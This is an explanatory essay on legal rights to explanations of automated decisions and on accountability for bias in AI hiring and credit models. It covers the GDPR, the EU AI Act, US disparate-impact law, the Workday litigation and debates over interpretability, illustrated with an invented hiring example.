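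The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that computers alone make about them. It was unclear what counted as meaningful until February 2025, when the EU's highest court ruled in the case of a person who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, an Austrian operator turned a customer down because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it gave her, including a score, contradicted the refusal by suggesting that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought she should receive the data used,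 the formula, her value on each factor and the ranges of data that lead to the same value. The expert thought Dun & Bradstreet should also supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court added in a press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that it could be appropriate to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may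 see.

The judgment also mentions a right to an explanation of the "mechanism" behind the decision. The Court meant which personal data the company used and how, not the activations inside a network. A circuit diagram with thousands of connections would probably fail the Court's test of intelligibility.

The "actually applied" standard is still hard to meet for a neural network, because neither feature scores nor a model's written reasoning reliably identifies what influenced a decision. The press release's suggestion is easier to follow, because a lender can change the applicant's income, run the model again and accurately report whether the decision changes.

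The GDPR gives this right only for decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, however, the Court held that producing a score counts as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The explanation also covers only one person's case, so the Austrian customer could learn that her address had counted against her and still not know whether the model gave lower scores to immigrants in general.

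### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on such a system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right also applies when a recruiter makes the final choice after reading a model's ranking. The employer or lender has to provide the explanation, but it may know very little about a model it bought from someone else.

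In July 2026 the EU changed the AI Act's timetable through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postpones obligations for high-risk systems used in areas such as employment and credit assessment. Under *Article 113* of the amended Act, these obligations now apply from 2 December 2027. They include a duty to examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination.

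Article 86 is in a different chapter, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the Omnibus does not change the dates of obligations it does not specifically address. On that reading, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. It is less clear how useful the right is before December 2027, because the article that defines high-risk systems is also postponed, and a company could argue that none of its systems legally counts as high-risk yet.

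Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. In the European Commission's template, developers must list the main datasets and, for text scraped from the web, the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken (smaller companies can list fewer).

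An outsider could learn from a summary like this that a model had trained on Reddit, but not which documents pair nurses with women. The summary would also leave out a reward like the one behind OpenAI's goblins, because a reward is not a dataset. The Act also requires developers to keep more detailed records, covering where the data came from and any methods for detecting biases in it, but only regulators can ask for these.

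In one respect, the Omnibus may make biases easier to find. The GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data, such as race and health, which an auditor may need in order to compare groups. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for using personal data in some kinds of bias detection.

### Reasons for a refused loan

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people who are refused credit the right to know the specific reasons. Under the regulation that implements it, a lender must name the principal factors, however complicated its model is, and cannot just reply that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had moved too recently.

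For the redlining model, an accurate notice would name the applicant's address and not mention race. The applicant would have no way to tell that this factor disadvantages Black applicants. A regulator or lawyer could find this out by comparing many applicants.

### Proving discrimination without finding its source

American discrimination law allows that kind of comparison. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group disproportionately, even if nobody intended the harm. In employment cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an available alternative that was less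 discriminatory.

None of these steps requires finding the source of a bias in training or inside a network. Under Title VII, if an applicant shows that the elements of a decision-making process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. Congress added this rule in 1991, long before employers used language models, but it suits those models well.

CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) notes that an employer's motive is irrelevant in these cases, so even a tool it adopted to increase diversity can create liability. This matters because recent models have mostly favoured women and Black applicants in hiring tests.

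For a rough check, federal guidelines from 1978 compare the groups' selection rates and treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact. In the invented hiring case, the model selected 25% of one group and 30% of the other:

$$\frac{0.25}{0.30} \approx 0.83$$

This is just above the threshold. But courts also consider statistical significance, and with 10,000 résumés in each group, the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Courts usually judge significance from real applicants, who differ in much more than their names, so the evidence is rarely as clear as in a paired test.

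The federal government has largely stopped using the doctrine. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop using it to enforce civil rights laws. Guidance on applying the doctrine to AI has also disappeared. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted fewer federal cases and more claims by state agencies and private plaintiffs.

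### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known private case shows how hard it can be to prove even that a disparity exists. Derek Mobley and three other job seekers are suing Workday, whose software helps companies manage hiring. They allege that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In May 2025, a federal court in California provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants could join.

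In January 2026, according to HR Dive, Workday argued that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. The court disagreed, and in July it refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The applicants have had less success in getting evidence. In an earlier order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Workday's statement that it had no group-membership information for the data it had used to evaluate bias. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes two more requests, which a magistrate judge rejected on 29 May 2026. Workday did not have to hand over the data from its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. It also did not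 have to produce its customers' records of applicants, because it had no legal right to obtain them on demand. Some of the customers had already told the plaintiffs to get the records from Workday.

Workday had to hand over reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire its staff. These reports may show who got jobs at one company, but they are a poor substitute for applicants' scores at thousands of others.

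The ruling on bias tests could also make such evidence harder to get. Maatman and colleagues, who write for corporate lawyers, advise companies to run their bias tests under the direction of counsel so that the results stay privileged. If a company follows this advice, the people affected by a bias may have to measure it themselves even when the company already knows how large it is.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to end the collective action over age, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions. It also says that the three disputed features came from two companies, were trained on different data and work differently for each customer, and that there is no evidence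 its AI scored most of the people who joined the case. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, since most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. A useful test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced with the features on and off.

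The court has not ruled on these arguments and will hear them on 9 March 2027. The plaintiffs must connect the software to a disparity, but they do not have to show how Workday's models acquired a bias. To make the connection, they need applicants' ages, scores and outcomes, and so far neither Workday nor its customers have given them the full set.

### State and city rules

Some state and local rules make employers produce or keep this kind of evidence. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools independently audited every year and to publish selection or scoring rates by sex and race, but not by age or disability. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using ZIP codes as a stand-in for a protected group.

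California's civil rights rules have covered automated hiring systems since October 2025 and require employers to keep the related data for four years. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require many businesses to explain on request how an automated system used a person's data in a significant decision, such as one about a job or a loan. California law may also matter to people elsewhere. In June 2026, according to Law360, the judge in the Workday case let the state-law claims continue because the company has its headquarters in California.

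### How deep the rules go

The table gives the deepest level of tracing that each rule requires, and who receives the information.

| Rule | What it demands | Who receives it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, right to information | Factors in a decision | The person affected | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Factors in a decision | The person affected | Applies, but of uncertain use until December 2027 |
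| AI Act, Article 53 | A summary of the data | The public | In force, with extra time for older models |
| AI Act, duty to examine data for bias | The data | The developer, with access for regulators | Postponed to December 2027 for hiring and credit |
| US duty to explain refused credit | Factors in a decision | The applicant | In force |
| Title VII, disparate impact | The outcome | A court | In force, but federal agencies have orders not to use it |
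| New York City audits | The outcome | The public | In force |
| Illinois employment law | The outcome, and no use of postcodes as a proxy | A state agency or court | In force |
| California privacy rules | Factors in a decision | The person affected | From January 2027 |

None of these rules requires anyone to identify the mechanism inside a network that produces a bias, or the stage of training when the bias arose. Even the duty to examine data for bias does not require a developer to show which examples the model learned the bias from.

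The AI Act lets regulators inspect AI systems themselves. The Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code. For high-risk systems, national authorities can obtain the training data and, if tests and documents prove insufficient, the source code. Whether this access helps them trace a bias depends on what it includes. A language model's preferences are in its parameters, so an inspector with only the code could not tell which applicants it favours. An inspector with the parameters could repeat Karvonen and Marks's experiment, and an inspector who also had the training data and checkpoints could start looking for the source of the bias.

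## Is partial understanding enough for accountability?

The law rarely requires anyone to trace a bias to its source. Whether the law should require this depends on what people would do with the answer. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must answer for a decision, correct it and bear the consequences, and much of that is possible without knowing how a network acquired its bias. It is less clear whether such accountability is enough to justify using an opaque model when someone's job, loan or health depends on the decision.

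### What each task requires

Suppose that the employer in the invented hiring case has measured the five-point gap (30% of the first group selected, 25% of the second) but nobody has explained it. Holding someone accountable for it involves six tasks:

| Task | What someone needs to know about the bias | Possible while the gap is unexplained? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the harm | That the bias exists, and how large it is | Yes, with paired résumés |
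| Stopping it | A change that removes it | Yes, if only by switching the model off |
| Giving an applicant reasons | Whether the name changed this decision, and what else counted | Partly, by rerunning the application |
| Assigning blame | Who could have found or prevented it, and what they knew at the time | Partly, from records of tests and warnings |
| Compensating | Who lost an interview because of it, and what that cost them | Roughly |
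| Preventing a repeat | Its cause, or a test that would catch it in the next model | Only by testing |

Compensation does not require a full understanding of the model. Suppose 10,000 real applicants from the second group applied, and the gap among them was the same as in the test. The model rejected 7,500 of them, and at least 500 of those would have got an interview under a name from the first group. (The number is higher if some other applicants benefited from their names, because the gap is losses minus gains.) If the employer has kept the model and the résumés, it can look for these people by running each application again with a name from the first group.

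An employer that has kept only a list of applicants can still divide compensation among those it rejected. If 500 people lost interviews and each loss is valued at £300, the total is £150,000, or £20 for each of the 7,500 rejected applicants. This underpays the people who lost interviews and pays thousands who didn't, but the employer can do it without knowing why the model was biased.

Preventing a bias from recurring depends much more on tracing it to its source. An employer can test each new model and reject the biased ones, but a developer who does not know the cause may keep producing them. Tests also detect only the biases that someone thought to test for.

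### Reasons that leave out the bias

A rejected applicant often wants to know what to do differently. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would have reversed the decision. Suppose a model gives 5 points for each year of experience, takes off 5 points for a name from the second group, and invites anyone with at least 60. An applicant from that group gets 15 points for three years of experience and 40 for everything else, then loses 5 for her name, so she scores 50. The employer can truthfully tell her that two more years of experience would have got her an interview, even though she would have needed only one more with a name from the first group.

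Pamuk notes in *Beyond Transparency* that useful counterfactuals concern things a person can change, so they exclude race and gender. This makes them practical as advice, but it also rules out the one counterfactual that would have revealed discrimination.

Pamuk's own objection to counterfactual advice is about power. Such advice makes a rejection the individual's problem to fix, and the individual has to take it on trust. Pamuk imagines parents receiving advice from a child-protection algorithm to move house or get mental health treatment if they want to keep their child. They could hardly refuse, even if the advice made no sense to them.

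Pamuk wants governments to justify the system as a whole, in terms the public can understand, by showing how it distributes benefits and burdens and comparing that distribution with standards set through politics. The same approach works for a private employer. If an applicant learns that the model invites 30% of one group and 25% of an equally qualified group, she learns of a disparity that she could not have found from advice about experience. She still doesn't know whether her name changed the outcome, so the employer should also rerun her application with a different name.

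### Simple models for serious decisions

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models people can read wherever decisions seriously affect people's lives. An employer using such a model would not need a separate explanation. An explanation of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, and an imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%.

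Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If the people filling in the forms make a mistake in 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

A model with three if-then rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts new arrests about as accurately. Rudin suggests that companies have little reason to offer such a model, because it would be hard to make money from three rules that anyone can copy.

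For data that come as a table of meaningful quantities, such as age or income, Rudin rejects the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms varied in accuracy by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

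In an August 2026 interview, Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin attributes this to noise. Data about loans, crime and health contain so much chance variation that they cannot show a complex model to be better than a simple one. Many quite different models then fit the data about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after the Japanese film. If $L(f)$ is the error of a model $f$, and $\varepsilon$ is a difference too small to matter, the set is

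$$\{\, f : L(f) \le L(f_{\text{best}}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Rudin says that the set often includes models that satisfy a fairness constraint. Suppose that the employer's model correctly predicts who will do well in the job 70% of the time, and that another model does so 69.5% of the time with no gap between the groups. The employer can then hardly justify the five-point gap by its model's accuracy, whatever caused the gap.

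Rudin's argument is weaker for tasks such as understanding images or language. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though developers can build some forms of interpretability into those models too. Rudin also reports never having met a high-stakes problem that required a black box. But three rules are not enough to interpret a résumé, because applicants may describe the same experience in many ways.

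Hiring, however, involves both reading a résumé and predicting how someone will perform, and simple models do well at noisy predictions like this one. An employer could use a language model only to extract facts, such as qualifications and years of experience, and then rank applicants with a short points table. The extraction might still be biased. For example, the model might count "led a project" as management experience more often under a man's name. But a person can check an extracted fact against the résumé, which is impossible with an overall score. The employer would also have to measure how much accuracy it lost by ignoring the rest of the résumé.

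### Reliability without an explanation

Medicine has long relied on treatments without knowing why they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they understood how it worked, and still do not know exactly how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong.

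Some writers conclude that doctors should choose the most accurate model, whether or not anyone can explain it. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) report that several authors have suggested that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice", and reply that preferring accurate black boxes may be one too. Grote gives one reason to take this reply seriously in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that opacity can make it harder to ensure that a model works for new patients and to combine its judgement with a doctor's.

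Maya Krishnan argues more broadly in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve it. A causal account of a network may not even help with justification. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of the paper also titled *Against Interpretability*, compares receiving such an account to asking a person for their reasons and hearing how their neurons are firing. The six tasks largely support Krishnan. Knowing which activations lowered an applicant's score would not show that she deserved a lower score, and a paired test can detect the discrimination without that knowledge.

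Relying on a track record works well when people can check the results. Beisbart gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with data suggest that a high fraction of the predictions are very accurate, so it is reasonable to believe the next one. An employer can't make this comparison for most applicants, because it never sees how the people it rejected would have performed.

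*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) suggests, as a partial remedy, hiring some applicants at random from those the model predicts will do badly and tracking how they perform. If they do as well as everyone else, the model was wrong about them. This would give employers evidence of how reliable the model is, although few may want to run the experiment.

A model can also be highly accurate and still biased. Suppose it selects people to interview from two groups of 10,000 applicants, and 2,750 in each group are qualified. It selects 3,000 people from the first group, including all the qualified ones, and 2,500 from the second, all of them qualified. It makes 250 mistakes in each group, so it is 97.5% accurate for both, but it gives interviews to 250 unqualified people in the first group and denies them to 250 qualified people in the second.

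An auditor who compares selection rates will find this gap, but may miss a bias that nobody suspects. Arcuschin and colleagues found preferences for Spanish skills and formal writing, which a standard audit by race and sex would not have covered. A well-known medical case shows how much a readable model can help. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The prediction was correct for past patients because hospitals usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, but using it to decide who needed intensive care could have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers preferred a less accurate but readable model, in which they could correct the weight given to asthma.

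Defenders of reliability answer that hospitals should use a model only for the task it was tested on. This answers the asthma case well, where the danger came from using the score for something new, but it helps less in hiring, where an unsuspected bias can affect the task the employer tested. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

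### Are people any easier to understand?

Human recruiters may also reject someone for reasons they cannot report. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues argue that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are and therefore hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. People explain their decisions by giving reasons, which are often rationalisations, and nobody asks them to describe their brain processes. Zerilli and colleagues see little justification for demanding more explanation from software than from a judge or a recruiter.

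Comparing the model with people helps the employer decide what to do about the five-point gap. If the employer's recruiters have a gap of eight points, going back to them would widen the gap. The employer should therefore measure both gaps before choosing.

AI's opacity may be less acceptable than people's even if it is no greater. Hill grants in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that AI may be as transparent as people, but objects that its hidden processes are less familiar. Human prejudice is fairly stable and predictable, whereas models differ from one another and change quickly, so they may discriminate in new ways that nobody knows to look for. Gao and colleagues' audit supports the point about change, since it found that racial bias had reversed. An employer who had learned to watch for bias against Black applicants could have ended up with the opposite bias after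 an upgrade.

Software is also easier to examine and redesign than a brain, which is a reason to expect more from its makers. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the aircraft's control system relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. It would not have been enough to say that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down, which is much how people explain one another's actions.

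Scale is another difference. A recruiter with a five-point bias who reads 200 résumés a year from the second group denies interviews to about ten people because of it, while a model with the same bias that reads a million denies interviews to 50,000. Applicants also lose second chances when employers share a model. Suppose ten employers each invite 25% of applicants from the second group. If they decide independently, someone who applies to all ten has about a 6% chance of getting no interview. If they all use the same model and it always gives the same answer, the chance is 75%. For the first group, the figures are about 3% and 70%. The shared model hurts people in both groups, but a person it rejects because of a name will face the same bias at every employer.

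### Records and verifiable procedure

Kroll and colleagues think accountability can rest on showing that a company followed its announced rules in every case, a condition they call procedural regularity. Publishing the source code would not show this, because the code leaves out the parameters and an applicant could not tell from it whether the company had used the published version in her case.

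One tool is the cryptographic commitment. Before using a model, a company publishes a short digital fingerprint computed from the model's file. The file stays secret, but if the company later has to show it to a court, an expert can recompute the fingerprint and check whether it matches. A different file would almost certainly produce a different fingerprint. Another tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a company convince outsiders that a program has a certain property without revealing the program.

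Such records would prevent the employer from quietly replacing the hiring model after a complaint, and would let a court rerun an application on the version that rejected it. Without the original model, neither the applicant nor the employer could establish whether her name had affected the decision.

But the biased model would pass a test of procedural regularity, because it applies the same parameters to every applicant. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that following a rule consistently does not make it a good rule, and warn that automation can "systematize and conceal discrimination." Proving that a model does not take race as an input would not help much either, since the model can infer race from a name.

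It would be more useful for the company to commit to an outcome, such as keeping the gap on a public set of paired résumés below one point, and let a court-appointed expert check it. Kim (2017) replies to Kroll and colleagues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes. Even a model that passes the paired test could reject more people from one group because they had fewer chances to gain experience, so the employer also has to look at what happens to real applicants.

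### When nobody could have predicted the bias

Records can show what a company did, but blame also requires that the company could have done otherwise. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines often make this condition impossible to meet. Normally, whoever had control of a machine is responsible for what it does. An operator who follows the manual is responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes.

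Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed, and the people running the building had no control over what it learned. Matthias concludes that it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Society can either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes no one can fairly be held responsible for the harm they cause.

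Unlike the lift's parameters, the hiring model's stay fixed after training, so the developer can test exactly what the employer will use. Nobody could have predicted a five-point gap by reading the parameters, but either company could have measured it. A duty to test for discrimination does not require anyone to foresee its particular form. Kroll and colleagues add that using a system that is hard to interpret, instead of one that people can govern, is itself a choice. Even Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

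Some biases may still be so unexpected that nobody deserves blame for missing them, such as a preference for applicants who play chess. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, describe blame as only one part of responsibility. People may also have a duty to explain their decisions to one another, public bodies have the same duty to citizens, and those who design or use a system should try to prevent it from causing harm. An employer with a good excuse for not knowing about a bias still has to explain its decisions and prevent more harm, and it loses that excuse once it has measured the gap in outcomes.

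Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large organisations had similar problems long before machine learning, because each person contributed only a little to the outcome. A model can make blame easier to pass on. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”*, an account of research on tools such as COMPAS, calls this "liability shielding". A recruiter who follows the model can point to its score, while one who overrules it has to defend the decision alone.

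The law can compensate people without settling who deserves blame. Under liability without fault, a company pays for the harm its product or activity causes even if it was careful. This also changes the incentive to investigate. If a bias costs applicants £150,000 a year, and finding and removing its cause would cost the developer £50,000, a developer that has to pay for the harm has a good reason to investigate. If it pays only when someone proves it was careless, it may prefer not to know what caused the bias.

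Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating new liability rules as a complete solution, since such rules may do little to preserve people's sense of moral responsibility. A profitable company might budget for the payments and keep using the biased model, so regulators would still need the power to stop the company from using it.

### Who owes what for the five-point gap

The employer should act as soon as it is confident of the measurement. If it receives 10,000 applications a month from the second group, about 500 people lose an interview every month it waits for an explanation. It should stop using the model for these decisions or correct the gap, for instance by having the developer edit the activations, and then test the model again. It owes rejected applicants notice of the gap, a fresh decision where that is still possible, and compensation where it is not. It should also keep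 the old model, since deleting it would destroy the best evidence of who lost out.

The developer owes the employer its test results and an honest account of what it did not test. It should also warn its other customers, who may well have the same problem. Because only the developer has the checkpoints, training data and reward scores, it has the main duty to look for the cause, or to let an independent investigator do so.

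The investigation's findings could change who pays and who has to act next. If the gap appears only when the employer adds a description of its company culture to the prompt, the employer can remove the description and should probably bear more of the cost. If the gap comes from 4,000 preference pairs that a contractor supplied, the developer can leave them out when it trains its next model, seek money from the contractor and alert anyone else who bought them. The applicants' losses are the same in either case, so their compensation shouldn't have to wait for the investigation.

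Investigators may instead find that the model learned a stereotype from its pretraining data broadly, not from any particular document or supplier. Other companies' models may have learned the same stereotype from similar text, so the employer should test them before switching to one.
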